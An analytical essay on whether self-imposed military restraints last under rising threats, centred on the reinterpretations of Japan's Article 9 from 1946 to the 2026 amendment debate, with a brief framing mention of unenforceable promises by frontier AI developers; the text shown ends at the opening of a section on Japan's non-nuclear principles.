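# How Durable Self-Imposed Military Restraint Has Been When Threats Rise, and What That Suggests for Frontier AI

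## What self-imposed restraint is and how to tell whether it lasted

Self-imposed military restraint is a limit that a state places on its own weapons or use of force and that no outside party can enforce. Japan's constitution, for example, renounces war. China has pledged not to use nuclear weapons first. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, before any treaty required it to. Several nuclear powers have declared moratoriums on test explosions and can lift them whenever they choose.

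Such a promise becomes hard to keep when a neighbour arms or an ally starts to look unreliable. The government then in office, often not the one that made the promise, has to decide whether to still honour it. Some developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) have also made promises that outsiders cannot enforce, which is one reason to study the military record.

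### Treaties, victors and unilateral promises

Treaties also often lack an outside enforcer, but they have a counterparty. *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements* (Telser, 1980) explains that an agreement can hold without an enforcer as long as each side gains more by continuing than by stopping. If one side cheats, the other's remedy is to end the agreement. Rivals can still punish the breach of a unilateral promise, by arming or by cutting trade, but they gave nothing in exchange for the promise, so they have no agreed concession to withdraw.

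A limit that a victor imposes also differs from self-imposed restraint, because an occupying army can enforce it. The Japanese and German restraints both started this way. American occupiers dismantled Japan's military, both physically and through Article 9 of the new constitution. According to an essay from the Cato Institute, a Washington think tank, many Japanese then embraced the restriction as their own. Japan was free to repeal the clause once the occupation ended in 1952, so the restriction counts as self-imposed from then on. West Germany's limits similarly passed from Allied control into domestic law and politics, though treaties also set some of them.

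International law complicates the definition a little, because a state's unilateral statements can legally bind it. New Zealand sued France in 1973 over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific, and France declined to appear. In 1974, the French president and his ministers announced in letters, speeches and press conferences that the tests would stop. In *Nuclear Tests Case (New Zealand v. France)*, the International Court of Justice found by nine votes to six that nothing remained to decide, because those statements had already bound France, even though it had received nothing in return.

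The International Law Commission (2006), the United Nations body that codifies international law, later set out when a declaration is legally binding. The wording must be clear and specific, and if its scope is in doubt, it is read narrowly. A state may not revoke a binding declaration arbitrarily, but a fundamental change of circumstances can justify revoking it, within strict limits. A government that wanted to revoke its pledge would argue that a sharply worse threat was such a change. So some pledges may be legally binding, but with nobody to enforce them, the state that made the pledge still decides whether to keep it.

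### Forms of promise

Promises differ in how much it takes to undo them. The table runs from the hardest to the easiest.

| Form | What it usually takes to undo it |
|---|---|
| Constitutional clause | A supermajority in parliament, often with a referendum |
| Statute | An ordinary majority, plus a second chamber or a president's signature in many systems |
| Parliamentary resolution | One new vote, with no law to rewrite |
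| Cabinet policy | A decision by ministers |
| Leader's statement | Another statement |

The rows differ mainly in their veto points: the people or bodies who must consent before the commitment can change.

How hard a constitution is to amend only roughly predicts how often it changes. Arend Lijphart's comparison of constitutions, which appears in *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?*, puts Germany and Japan in the same top group for difficulty. Yet Germany has amended its constitution dozens of times since 1949, while Japan went more than seventy years without amending its own. *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (Ginsburg and Melton, 2014) offers a reason, finding that the formal rule predicts constitutional change less well than "amendment culture", measured by how often a country amended its previous constitution.

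A clause's text and its interpretation can also belong on different rows. If parliament and the voters must approve any change to the wording, but the cabinet alone decides what the clause covers, the restraint is in practice about as firm as a cabinet policy.

### Outcomes and routes of change

A state has kept its promise if it still forgoes everything that the promise ruled out when the state made it. It has narrowed the promise if it keeps the wording but does or owns something that the promise was originally understood to forbid. It has suspended the promise if it openly sets the promise aside and commits to returning to it. It has abandoned the promise if it renounces it, or if it does what the promise forbids without claiming that the promise still applies.

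Sorting cases this way requires establishing what each promise originally meant, because a government that has narrowed its promise has an incentive to say it kept it. The best evidence of the original meaning is what ministers told parliament, allies or rivals at the time. Suspension also gradually becomes abandonment if years pass and nobody resumes the restraint. And we can't yet tell whether a promise is durable if no one has had a reason to break it.

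Governments reach these outcomes by several routes. Take an imaginary country whose constitution contains the sentence "The state shall keep no bombers."

| Route | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Amendment: changing the words | Parliament and the voters replace "no bombers" with "no more than forty bombers". |
| Reinterpretation: keeping the words but changing what they permit | The cabinet announces that the sentence only ever covered bombers for attack, and buys some for defence. |
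| Exception: adding a circumstance in which the promise does not apply | The cabinet upholds the ban except while a neighbour is massing troops. |
| Redefinition of a key term | The defence ministry defines a bomber as an aircraft above fifty tonnes, and orders one of forty-eight. |
| Hedging: building the means to abandon the promise quickly while observing it | A state factory makes only airliners, on tooling that could turn out bombers within six months. |

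Redefinition is really a species of reinterpretation. It deserves its own row because it tends to happen in technical documents that few people read.

In political science, *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* (Mahoney and Thelen, 2012) gives a similar list: displacement (new rules replace old ones), layering (new rules are added to old ones), conversion (officials put the same rules to new uses) and drift (the rules stay the same while circumstances change). Drift is not in the table above, and it is easy to miss. For example, if missiles take over the work of bombers, the imaginary country can keep its promise fully without giving anything up.

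Mahoney and Thelen also predict which kind of change to expect. They expect layering when opponents of change hold strong vetoes and the rule leaves officials little discretion, and drift when vetoes are strong but officials have a lot of discretion. When vetoes are weak, they expect displacement if officials have little discretion and conversion if they have a lot. For military promises, this implies that a precisely worded, well-defended ban will collect exceptions before anyone repeals it. Their scheme also implies that strong vetoes will block reinterpretation, since they reason that a veto can extend to how officials apply a rule. But that depends on who interprets the rule, because a cabinet that lacks the votes to amend a clause may be able to reinterpret it without anyone's approval.

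Hedging is the hardest route to identify because the hedging state has not broken any commitment. Hymans (2011), in *Veto Players, Nuclear Energy, and Nonproliferation*, warns against inferring a state's intentions from its equipment. He uses the example of Japan's civilian plutonium programme, which may look like a weapons option held in reserve but may instead be left over from an old policy that too many bodies have the power to keep in place.

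### Why anyone would believe a promise without an enforcer

A government that plans to cheat will make the same promise as one that means it, so a promise alone doesn't show which kind of government made it. In the 1950s the economist Thomas Schelling proposed that a state can make a threat of war believable by ensuring that backing down would be impossible or ruinous.

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways a leader can make a commitment believable. A leader can tie hands, which means arranging to suffer later if the commitment is broken. The usual penalty is an audience cost, the political damage from breaking a public promise. Or a leader can sink costs, which means spending something up front that can't be recovered whatever the leader does later. The standard example is mobilising troops. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either method,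 and on average they do better by tying hands, even though this carries a higher risk of war. He conceded that the logic ruling out bluffing in the model does not apply in every real case.

Fearon was writing about threats and commitments to act, but his distinction also applies to promises not to act. A president who vows on television never to build a weapon is tying hands, while one who destroys an existing stockpile is sinking costs. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, treats tying hands as commitment and sinking costs as signalling. The difference matters greatly for durability. A sunk cost is evidence of what the present leader wants, but it gives a successor no reason to hold back, since the money is gone either way.

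Few real cases involve only one kind of cost. Destroying a stockpile is a sunk cost, but it also ties hands somewhat, because a successor would have to pay to rebuild it. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, argues that such mixtures are normal and adds two more kinds of cost. Installment costs fall due in the future whatever happens, such as the upkeep of a foreign base. Reducible costs are paid now, but the signaller can offset them later by keeping its word. In Quek's experiments, all four kinds made a signal more credible when the cost was high, but only reducible costs did when it was low. A pledge with a low audience cost was therefore no more credible than a pledge with none, which is discouraging for the many military promises made only in speeches.

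In the introduction to a book on the subject, Reiter (2025) doubts that states tie their hands at all. He argues that leaders fear being drawn into the wrong war, so they make flexible commitments that they can get out of. His evidence concerns promises to fight, mostly during the Cold War. If leaders are also wary of binding themselves to restraint, those promises should be vague and depend on unstated conditions from the start, and their original wording deserves as much attention as any later breach.

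### The condition for keeping a promise

A government keeps a promise as long as the gain from breaking it stays below the combined cost. In symbols, it keeps the promise while

$$G < C_D + C_R + C_T$$

where $G$ is the gain from breaking it, $C_D$ the domestic political cost, $C_R$ the cost to the state's reputation abroad, and $C_T$ the cost of retaliation, including any arms race that follows. This is a one-sided relative of Telser's rule, in which a party stops when the gain from stopping now exceeds the expected present value of continuing. The present-value part matters in a crisis. A leader who fears invasion within the year will not give much weight to the country's reputation in ten.

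A rising threat raises $G$ and can also lower the costs. Suppose that $G$ is 5 and the three costs are 3, 2 and 2. The costs total 7, so the government keeps its word. A rival then deploys new missiles. $G$ rises only to 6, but frightened voters now forgive a breach, so $C_D$ falls from 3 to 1. The costs now total 5, and the government breaks its word. Retaliation may also deter the government less if the rival has already done most of what it could do.

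The same arithmetic shows why narrowing is tempting. In the calm year, an outright breach would gain 5 and cost 7. If a quiet reinterpretation would gain 3 and cost 1, the government comes out ahead by 2 without announcing a change. More generally, if $g$ and $c$ are the gain and cost of a partial breach and $C$ is the total cost of a full one, narrowing is the government's best option whenever $g - c$ is greater than both zero and $G - C$.

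On its own, the condition is close to a truism, because anyone can explain a kept promise afterwards by supposing that the consequences of breaking it must have been severe. It needs a theory of what determines its terms.

### Three explanations of durability

One explanation is that restraint lasts while a state gives up little by it. A state protected by an ally gains little from the arms it has renounced, so $G$ stays small. This protection is often extended deterrence, one state's promise to defend another, including with nuclear weapons. If this explanation is right, states should loosen their promises soon after a threat grows or the ally wavers, whatever the public feels about war, and states without a protector should drop their promises sooner than states with one. An ally can also put pressure on a state's restraint by asking it to help fight the ally's wars. *Explaining Japanese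 Antimilitarism*, an article in the journal *International Security*, lists fear of such entrapment alongside pacifism and antitraditionalism as sources of Japan's restraint, and finds that neither norms nor power alone can explain it.

Another school holds that norms and national identity change what leaders want, so they no longer see the forbidden option as a gain. *Where do norms come from?* (Miyashita 2007) presents the case for this view before criticizing it. Kenneth Waltz, a leading theorist of power politics, expected in 1993 that Japan and Germany would soon have nuclear weapons, but neither country acquired them. Peter Katzenstein pointed out that Japan's security policy had hardly changed since the mid-1970s, even though its standing in the world had changed greatly.

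Miyashita objects that this leaves the norms unexplained. Defeat did not turn France pacifist after Napoleon, or Germany after the First World War. He thinks Japanese pacifism survived largely because Japan remained at peace and most Japanese credited the American alliance with helping to keep it that way. Even Thomas Berger, who stresses culture, allows that without American guarantees Germany and Japan would probably have had to build much stronger forces. So while the protection holds, we would expect restraint whether it came from norms or from the low risk of going without stronger forces. Evidence for norms has to come from times when protection weakened and leaders still did not want the military option they had given up, ideally from private records, where they had no audience to please.

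The remaining explanation is that other people or institutions can block leaders from breaking the promise, even when those leaders want to break it and expect to gain from it. Hymans argues that the more entrenched veto players a country has in nuclear policy, the less likely it is to decide to build the bomb. If five bodies must agree and each has an independent 80 per cent chance of doing so, the proposal passes about a third of the time. A democracy does not necessarily have many veto players. India was democratic and strongly opposed to nuclear weapons when its Atomic Energy Act of 1948 put nuclear affairs under a commission that answered directly to the prime minister.

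Evidence for the institutional view would include leaders who tried to change the policy and failed, or a policy change soon after a veto disappeared. Unlike the other two accounts, Hymans's also implies that a country whose institutions protect its restraint should find it just as hard to tighten that restraint, because vetoes block change in both directions. Hymans expected Japan to have great difficulty either acquiring nuclear weapons or giving up its plutonium programme.

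These explanations can all be partly true of one country. Hymans fairly complains that case studies tend to favour a single model or make "vague claims of 'multicausality'". Researchers can avoid both problems by asking, in order, whether the threat rose, whether leaders then wanted to be free of the promise, and whether anyone stopped them.

### Limits of the method

The cases are few and not independent. Japan and West Germany were both defeated in the same war, occupied, and then protected by the United States, so counting them as two separate confirmations overstates the evidence. Historians also tend to write about promises that lasted for decades or collapsed in public, because minor pledges that ministries quietly forgot leave little trace. The known cases therefore probably make restraint look more durable and more dramatic than it usually is.

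Scholars disagree even about how much restraint Japan has shown. Miyashita calls Japan an anomaly because it spends so little on defence relative to its economy. Jennifer Lind, looking at total spending and capabilities, ranked it among the world's leading military powers.

Threat levels are harder to measure. A government that wants to escape a promise has a motive to exaggerate the danger, its opponents have a motive to play it down, and historians have to work from documents written by both. Judging the threat by how the state responded would be circular, because the response is what we are trying to explain. It is safer to start from events that both sides acknowledged at the time, such as a neighbour's first nuclear test or an invasion next door, even if they drew opposite lessons.

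## Japan's Article 9: an unamended text with a changing meaning

Article 9 of Japan's constitution has two paragraphs. In the first, the Japanese people "forever renounce war as a sovereign right of the nation", along with the threat or use of force to settle international disputes. The second says Japan will never maintain "land, sea, and air forces, as well as other war potential", and denies the state the right of belligerency, meaning the legal powers of a country at war. Japan has not amended the article since the constitution took effect in May 1947, but it now has destroyers, fighter jets and more than 200,000 people in uniform, and has ordered cruise missiles that can reach the Asian mainland.

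An amendment needs the support of two thirds of all members of each house of the Diet, Japan's parliament, and then a majority in a national referendum. The Diet passed no law on how to hold such a referendum until 2007, so for sixty years none could be held. The Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), the conservative party that has governed for most of the time since its founding in 1955, has always wanted to amend the constitution but has never got as far as a formal proposal. Cabinets have reinterpreted Article 9 instead, a step that requires no vote outside the cabinet.

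### From no forces to minimum forces, 1946–1959

The occupation forces directed the drafting of the new constitution, as Chijiwa recounts in *The Constitution and National Defense*. General Douglas MacArthur, who ran the occupation, wanted Japan to renounce war even for its own security. His staff thought the ban on war for Japan's own security was unrealistic and left it out of the draft.

Prime Minister Shigeru Yoshida nevertheless read the draft almost that strictly. In June 1946 he told parliament that it renounced even defensive war by ruling out armed forces and belligerency, though it did not directly deny a right of self-defence. A Communist member, Sanzo Nosaka, objected that a war to repel an invader was just. Yoshida answered that governments had waged most recent wars in the name of self-defence, and that recognising such a right would do harm. Iwama (2024), in *憲法改正問題について* ("On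 the Question of Constitutional Amendment"), likewise describes Article 9 as a provision for having no arms at all. Japan narrowed its promise from that original meaning within a decade.

A Diet committee under Hitoshi Ashida added the words "in order to accomplish the aim of the preceding paragraph" before the draft's ban on forces. Ashida later argued that the ban therefore covered only forces meant for aggression, which would leave Japan free to build any army it wanted for defence. His reading could have made all the later reinterpretations unnecessary, but no cabinet has adopted it. Governments chose a more modest argument, which kept a real limit in place but meant they had to find a new justification whenever they wanted to do more.

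The first occasion was the Korean War. North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, and the American divisions garrisoning Japan left to fight there. In July MacArthur told Yoshida to create a National Police Reserve of 75,000 men. The legal argument was that the reserve was a police force, which Article 9 does not mention. The reserve soon had American tanks, which the government called "special vehicles". The cabinet created the reserve by order under occupation powers, without a vote in the Diet, so this step is weak evidence of how well a free Japan would have kept its commitment.

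After the occupation ended in April 1952, the government had to defend the force as its own policy. That November it announced that "war potential" meant a force with the equipment and organisation to wage modern war, and that Japan's did not qualify. This is what the previous section called redefining a key term. Mosaburo Suzuki, a Socialist leader, had already asked the Supreme Court to declare the police reserve unconstitutional. The court dismissed his case in October 1952, saying it could rule only on concrete disputes between parties, which made it much harder for opponents of rearmament to use the courts.

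In 1954, as the United States pressed Japan to take on more of its own defence, the Diet created the Self-Defense Forces (SDF), with ground, maritime and air branches. The upper house passed a resolution the same year against sending them abroad. A force with jets and warships was hard to reconcile with the 1952 definition of "war potential". That December a new cabinet under Ichiro Hatoyama therefore argued that Article 9 leaves Japan its inherent right of self-defence, and that forces reasonably necessary for that purpose are not "war potential". Later governments settled on the phrase "minimum necessary". The SDF could fight only in response to an attack on Japan, when no other means would do, and with no more force than necessary.

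The government has long held that the "minimum necessary" level of force depends on the international situation and the state of military technology. So if a neighbour doubles its air force, Japan can buy more fighters and still claim to be at the minimum. Article 9 is an odd restraint because a rising threat loosens it automatically, without a breach or a new interpretation. But intercontinental ballistic missiles, long-range strategic bombers and attack aircraft carriers stayed off limits whatever the threat.

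The Supreme Court came closest to ruling on this in the Sunagawa case. In 1957 protesters entered an American air base in Sunagawa, near Tokyo. The trial court acquitted them in March 1959 because it considered the American forces in Japan unconstitutional "war potential". That December the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the decision. It found that Japan keeps its right of self-defence, that the ban on war potential covers only forces under Japan's own command, and that courts should not review a treaty as political as the security treaty with the United States unless it is obviously unconstitutional. American documents released decades later show that the chief justice had discussed the case with the US ambassador before the ruling.

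The judgment did not settle whether the SDF were constitutional. A district court in Sapporo ruled in 1973 that they were unconstitutional, but a higher court overturned that ruling, and the Supreme Court ended the case in 1982 without deciding the question. Japan's courts have never forced a government to give up a weapon or call off a deployment under Article 9.

### Defending other countries, and keeping the peace in them

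In October 1972 the government tightened the promise, or at least stated a limit it had previously left vague. Answering a Socialist's question, it told the upper house that Japan had the right of collective self-defence under international law but that the constitution did not allow Japan to use it. Collective self-defence means using force to defend another state under attack. The UN Charter permits it, and military alliances depend on it.

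The argument was that the constitution recognises the people's right to live in peace and protects their lives, liberty and pursuit of happiness, so the state must be able to defend them. It may use force only when an armed attack would fundamentally overturn those rights, and then only to the minimum extent necessary. The constitution therefore rules out collective self-defence, which responds to an attack on another country. This conclusion assumes that such an attack could never put the Japanese people in that kind of danger. Shinzo Abe's government challenged that assumption forty-two years later.

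The 1972 statement addressed worries in the Diet that the United States, still at war in Vietnam, would draw Japan into a similar war. A constitutional bar gave Japan a respectable reason to stay out. The statement was not a response to a new threat to Japan, and President Nixon's visit to Beijing that February had eased tensions in East Asia.

During the Gulf War of 1990–91, nobody was threatening Japan, but the United States wanted it to contribute people as well as money. The government introduced a bill in October 1990 to send the SDF in support of the coalition, but withdrew it within weeks after meeting opposition in the Diet and giving unconvincing answers about its legality. Japan paid about $13 billion instead. Kuwait left Japan out when it took out newspaper advertisements to thank the countries that had freed it, and the embarrassment did much to change minds in the LDP.

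In June 1992 the Diet passed a law allowing the SDF to join United Nations peacekeeping missions. The law rested on the argument that peacekeeping is not a "use of force" if soldiers fire only to protect themselves. It set five conditions: a ceasefire, the consent of the warring parties, impartiality, withdrawal if any of these ceased to hold, and the minimum use of weapons. The Diet also suspended the riskier duties, such as monitoring disarmament and patrolling buffer zones, until 2001. That autumn about 600 army engineers went to Cambodia to repair roads and bridges.

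### The Cabinet Legislation Bureau and the change of 2014

The Cabinet Legislation Bureau, a small office of government lawyers, maintained these distinctions. It checks every bill before the cabinet sends it to the Diet, advises ministers on what the constitution allows, and used to answer for the government when opposition members asked about Article 9. Its opinions do not legally bind the cabinet, but because the Supreme Court avoided the subject, the bureau's view was in practice final. Prime ministers who disliked it usually gave way, because overruling the bureau would have meant admitting that decades of official answers were wrong.

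The bureau's independence rested on custom. Its officials were seconded from the ministries, and the deputy director normally succeeded the director, so each new head had spent years defending the existing interpretation. No law required the cabinet to follow this practice. The bureau could effectively block a new interpretation only as long as prime ministers chose not to appoint someone else as director.

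Abe had wanted to lift the ban on collective self-defence since his first term. He set up a panel on it in 2007 but resigned that year, and his successor shelved its report. When he returned to office in December 2012, the threats were plainer. Chinese ships were regularly entering the waters around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims, and North Korea carried out its third nuclear test in February 2013. That spring Abe proposed to loosen the constitution's amendment rule so that simple majorities in the Diet could send an amendment to the voters. The proposal was unpopular, even with some supporters of revising Article 9, and he dropped it.

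In August 2013 Prime Minister Shinzo Abe appointed Ichiro Komatsu, a diplomat who favoured permitting collective self-defence, to head the Cabinet Legislation Bureau, where he had never worked. The outgoing director, Tsuneyuki Yamamoto, moved to the Supreme Court. At his first press conference as a judge, he said it would be very hard to permit collective self-defence without amending the constitution. Komatsu fell ill and resigned in May 2014, but his successor, a career member of the bureau, did not resist the change. According to the *Mainichi Shimbun*, the bureau received the final text of the reinterpretation on 30 June and telephoned the next day to say it had no comment.

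On 1 July 2014 the cabinet adopted the new interpretation. The cabinet kept almost all of the 1972 reasoning but changed the conclusion, arguing that in the current security environment an attack on another country might threaten Japan's survival.

| Condition for using force | Before July 2014 | Since July 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An armed attack on Japan | An armed attack on Japan, or an attack on a country close to it that threatens Japan's survival and clearly endangers its people's most basic rights |
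| Alternatives | No other suitable means | The same |
| Scale | The minimum necessary | The same |

Komeito, the LDP's coalition partner, was largely responsible for the demanding wording of the new trigger, because its Buddhist supporters disliked the reinterpretation. Removing one veto did not give Abe everything he wanted, because he still needed Komeito's votes to turn the decision into law. In June 2015 three constitutional scholars, one of them invited by the LDP itself, told a lower-house commission that the bills were unconstitutional. Former heads of the bureau also testified against the bills. The Diet still passed them in September, after large demonstrations outside.

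The cabinet initially judges whether Japan's survival is at stake, and how much the change permits depends on that judgment. In November 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told the Diet that a Chinese attack on Taiwan involving warships could meet the test. Under the 1972 interpretation, Japan could have fought in such a war only if China attacked Japan itself.

### Counterstrike missiles

Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. During Chinese exercises around Taiwan that August, five missiles landed in Japan's exclusive economic zone, and in October North Korea fired a missile over Japan. In December Fumio Kishida's cabinet decided to acquire "counterstrike capability", the means to hit targets on an enemy's territory. Japan would buy American Tomahawk cruise missiles and extend the range of one of its own missiles.

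Unlike the 2014 decision, this one hardly needed a new legal argument. Hatoyama's government had told the Diet in 1956 that the constitution could not require the country to sit and wait for destruction, and that striking missile bases would be lawful if there were no other defence. Japan had not bought the weapons to do so, and in 1959 the head of the defence agency added that keeping weapons that threatened other countries with attack was not the constitution's intent. Kishida's government kept the 1956 position and argued that conditions had changed enough for counterstrike missiles to fall within the minimum needed for self-defence, though it still ruled out striking first.

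Decades of official restraint had therefore rested partly on policy that people mistook for constitutional law. The spending limit, the arms export rules and the non-nuclear principles were also policies of this kind, and cabinets could change them on their own.

### What the clause still prevented

Even after reinterpretation, Article 9 still limited what Japanese troops could do in Iraq. Junichiro Koizumi's government wanted to show support for Washington after the American invasion, and in 2003 the Diet passed a special law that sent the SDF but confined them to reconstruction and supply work in "non-combat areas". About 600 ground troops spent two and a half years in the southern town of Samawah, purifying water and repairing schools, while Dutch and later British and Australian soldiers provided security. When asked in 2004 to define a non-combat area, Koizumi said it was wherever the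 SDF were operating. That definition was absurd as law, but the law did restrict what the troops did. The ground troops came home in 2006 without having killed anyone or lost anyone to enemy fire.

The air force, by contrast, flew armed coalition troops into Baghdad. In April 2008 the Nagoya High Court found that these flights violated Article 9, because Baghdad was a combat zone and the transport formed part of other countries' use of force. But the court also rejected the plaintiffs' claims, so the government had technically won and could not appeal. It continued the flights until the end of the year.

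Article 9 can still help Japanese leaders limit what they do for an ally. In March 2026 President Trump asked Japan to help secure the Strait of Hormuz during the war with Iran. According to Financial News' *67% of Japanese Oppose Sending JSDF to the Middle East* (2026), Takaichi reportedly cited Article 9 as a limit on sending forces into combat zones. The same report cites a Yomiuri poll from the days after their summit, in which 67 per cent of respondents opposed sending the navy and 24 per cent supported it. The clause was useful to Takaichi here, even though she has wanted to revise the constitution for her whole career.

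### Antimilitarism or American protection

Katzenstein and Berger explain this record mainly by culture. In *Cultures of Antimilitarism* (1998), Berger traced it to the lesson many Japanese drew from the war, that their own military had led the country into disaster and had to be kept weak. Political parties then built that lesson into laws and compromises that later leaders could change only gradually. In *Pacifism or Passing the Buck?* (2004), Lind argued instead that Japan did as little for its own defense as it safely could, relying on the United States for the rest, and did more when the threat grew or American support looked doubtful.

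Lind's account better explains how much Japan armed. In the late 1970s and 1980s, the Soviet Union built up its Pacific fleet, and after Vietnam, Japanese leaders doubted that the United States would sustain its commitments. Japan bought large numbers of modern fighters and submarine-hunting aircraft and agreed to defend sea lanes out to a thousand nautical miles. The official reading of Article 9 did not change, so anyone who judged Japan's restraint by its constitutional doctrine would have missed most of this buildup.

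Lind's account explains 1990 less well. The United States pressed Japan hard, and LDP leaders wanted to send at least a token force, but domestic politics kept them from passing the bill. A defender of Lind can fairly reply that Japan, as a free rider, had an interest in staying home while others fought, but that does not explain why the government tried to send troops and failed.

Yoshida's dealings with Washington in 1951 are harder to assign to either side. The American envoy John Foster Dulles pressed him to build an army of more than 300,000 men. Yoshida refused, citing the constitution, the economy and public feeling. He also reportedly let the Socialists know that he would welcome demonstrations against rearmament during Dulles's visit. If the story is true, he was using the public's antimilitarism as a bargaining tool to keep Japan's defence spending low, which worked only because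 the antimilitarism was real.

Reliance on the United States also does not predict the timing of the 2014 decision. North Korea first tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, and within a year Abe wanted to lift the ban on collective self-defence. The change came only when a prime minister who wanted it stayed in office long enough to replace the head of the bureau. Public opinion did not stop it either, although polls at the time showed more people against the new interpretation than for it. The case seems to fit the institutional explanation best, because leaders already wanted to be free of the promise and the change followed soon after a veto disappeared.

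Polls from 2026 suggest that antimilitarism in Japan now applies more to fighting abroad than to owning weapons. The Yomiuri Shimbun's *74% of Japanese want stronger defence* (2026) reports that 74 per cent backed stronger defence and 58 per cent backed more spending on it, in a survey by the newspaper and the Japan Institute of International Affairs. But in an April poll by the business daily *Nikkei*, only 12 per cent would have sent forces to Hormuz before the war ended, and another 36 per cent would have done so afterwards, according to Financial News' *Japan Accelerates Toward a 'Country Able to Wage War'* (2026). APARC's *Energy Security Nudges Japanese Opinion on Military Deployment in Iran* describes a Stanford experiment with a similar result. Mentioning Japan's energy security moved opinion slightly towards a deployment, but respondents still leaned against it, which the researchers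 connected with Article 9. The clearest sign of a norm here is how little this appeal to self-interest moved people, since a public that cared only about cost and risk might also refuse to send ships into a war.

### The amendment effort of 2026

Komeito, which had slowed every change since 1999, left the coalition in October 2025. The LDP replaced it with the Japan Innovation Party (JIP), which wants a more drastic revision of Article 9 than the LDP does. In the lower-house election of 8 February 2026, the LDP won 316 of 465 seats. Jiji Press' *Majority Hope Constitutional Revision Debate to Advance* (2026) notes that this gave the LDP alone the two-thirds majority needed in that house to propose an amendment.

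Takaichi told the LDP's annual convention in April that she wanted to hold the next one "with a proposal for a constitutional amendment in sight". Japan Today's *Path to amendment uncertain 80 years after promulgation of Japan Constitution* (2026) reports that the party has since moved that convention up to February 2027, so she has less than a year from that speech to meet her goal. She has not promised a referendum by then, or even a vote in the Diet.

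The upper house is the main obstacle. It has 248 members, so a proposal needs 166 votes. The coalition lacks even a simple majority there and must find at least 42 votes elsewhere. In June, Ryall (2026) wrote in *Japan prepares to drop its pacifist mask as the right rises* that Takaichi's pro-amendment allies already held more than two thirds of that house. Both counts can be right, because the larger one appears to include opposition parties that favour some amendment but have not agreed to this one.

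Even the governing parties have not agreed on a text. The LDP would keep Article 9 unchanged and add an Article 9-2 that mentions the SDF. The JIP would delete the second paragraph, which bans war potential, and establish a "national defense force". The Democratic Party for the People, whose votes the LDP could use in the upper house, also objects to the LDP's version, according to a comment in Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper. The Diet got further with an emergency clause, which in a disaster or an armed attack would let legislators stay on past their terms or let the cabinet issue decrees with the force of law. But the LDP has not pushed for a committee to draft even that clause, because it fears the opposition parties' reaction.

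By November the upper-house commission on the constitution was still arguing about whether to speed up amendment. An LDP member called it "extremely abnormal" that the people had never had a vote on amendment, and the Communist Party's policy chief replied that the public had other priorities, according to Xinhua's *Japan's ruling LDP push to accelerate constitutional revision debate draws opposition* (2026). His party voted against the constitution in 1946 but now defends it. Two weeks later, the commission heard witnesses on online advertising and foreign interference in referendums, according to the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (日本時事新聞, 2026). It is sensible to settle these issues before a vote, but doing so takes time.

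Politicians are much keener than voters to add the SDF to Article 9. In a Kyodo News survey on 11 February, 81.1 per cent of respondents supported the change. The respondents were almost certainly members of the newly elected lower house, because Kyodo approached exactly 465 people, the number of seats in the chamber. The Standard's *More than 80pc in Japan back enshrining Self Defense Forces in constitution* presents the result as the opinion of the country.

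Public support for amending the constitution depends heavily on what pollsters ask. A Jiji survey, reported in Adnkronos' *Majority in Japan Backs Constitutional Amendments*, found that 53.2 per cent wanted to amend it in some way. On Article 9 itself, 42.2 per cent wanted an amendment, up from 36.2 per cent in the previous survey, and 38.6 per cent wanted no change, down from 40.5 per cent. An *Asahi Shimbun* poll asked about urgency instead. The blog post *People Don't Want Immediate Constitutional Amendment* (2026) reports that 62 per cent saw no need to speed up and 33 per cent wanted an amendment soon. Although 84 per cent of the *Asahi*'s respondents felt threatened by China's military power, voters seem to doubt that changing the constitution would do much about it.

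The political scientist Shiro Sakaiya starts from this gap in *Rethinking Japan's Constitution for a New Era* (2026). He cites the UTokyo-Asahi Survey from March and April 2026 to show that support for Takaichi does not extend to her plans for the constitution. Voters broadly approve of the military build-up but see less need than the LDP does to amend a clause that forbids military forces.

### Whether an amendment would protect the constitution

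Sakaiya concludes that Japan should amend Article 9 to defend constitutionalism, the principle that a constitution limits the government. Every reinterpretation described above has widened the gap between the text and the forces that exist. If citizens get used to their state having an army that the constitution forbids, they have less reason to expect the government to obey the rest of the constitution. Explaining away Article 9 also gives cabinets a precedent for explaining away other clauses.

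The legal scholar Craig Martin, whose position is close to that of Article 9's defenders, had already made a version of this case. In *How and Why Japan Should Amend its War-Renouncing Article 9*, he argues that the ban on maintaining forces has become "a threat to the normative power of the Constitution as a whole" and proposes deleting the second paragraph, which contains it. But he wants precise limits on the use of force. He warns that vague phrases in earlier LDP drafts, such as "international cooperation activities", could let Japan take part in an unlawful war without breaching its own constitution. On his view, an LDP amendment could therefore still weaken constitutionalism.

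Opponents of amending Article 9 think it restrains governments because its text is much stricter than current practice. Governments have had to explain why each expansion was still the minimum needed for self-defence, and to accept conditions that the opposition could hold them to. The LDP insists that naming the SDF in the constitution would change nothing. In Xinhua's *Representatives from across Japanese society call for safeguarding pacifist constitution* (2026), Ryuichi Ozawa, a professor emeritus in Tokyo, calls that claim untenable because the amendment could alter the SDF's legal status and authority. Masahiko Shimizu, a constitutional scholar, fears in the same report that it would open the way to full collective self-defence. Xinhua is a Chinese state agency with an interest in the outcome, but the legal worry does not depend on who reports it. Lawyers commonly hold that a later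 provision overrides an earlier one where they conflict, and a future cabinet could use that rule to treat the ban on war potential as having no effect.

Others object that revision is pointless. *The Diplomat*'s article *Japan's Constitutional Theater* (2026) argues that it "solves the wrong problem" and creates new complications. The SDF can already do most of what the LDP wants under the existing interpretation, while a referendum would use up political effort and might fail. Abe himself gave this objection some support in 2018, when he told the Diet that the SDF would remain constitutional even if voters rejected an amendment to recognise them.

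## Japan's non-nuclear principles, spending limit and arms export ban

Between 1967 and 1976, Japanese prime ministers and their cabinets renounced nuclear weapons, stopped almost all arms exports and capped defence spending at about 1 per cent of national output. These are three of Japan's best-known military restraints, but none was in the constitution, and a cabinet could end any of them at an ordinary meeting. They faced the same threats as Article 9, mostly under the same governing party. If legal rank determined how long a restraint lasts, all three should have ended early.

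### The non-nuclear principles and the secret port calls

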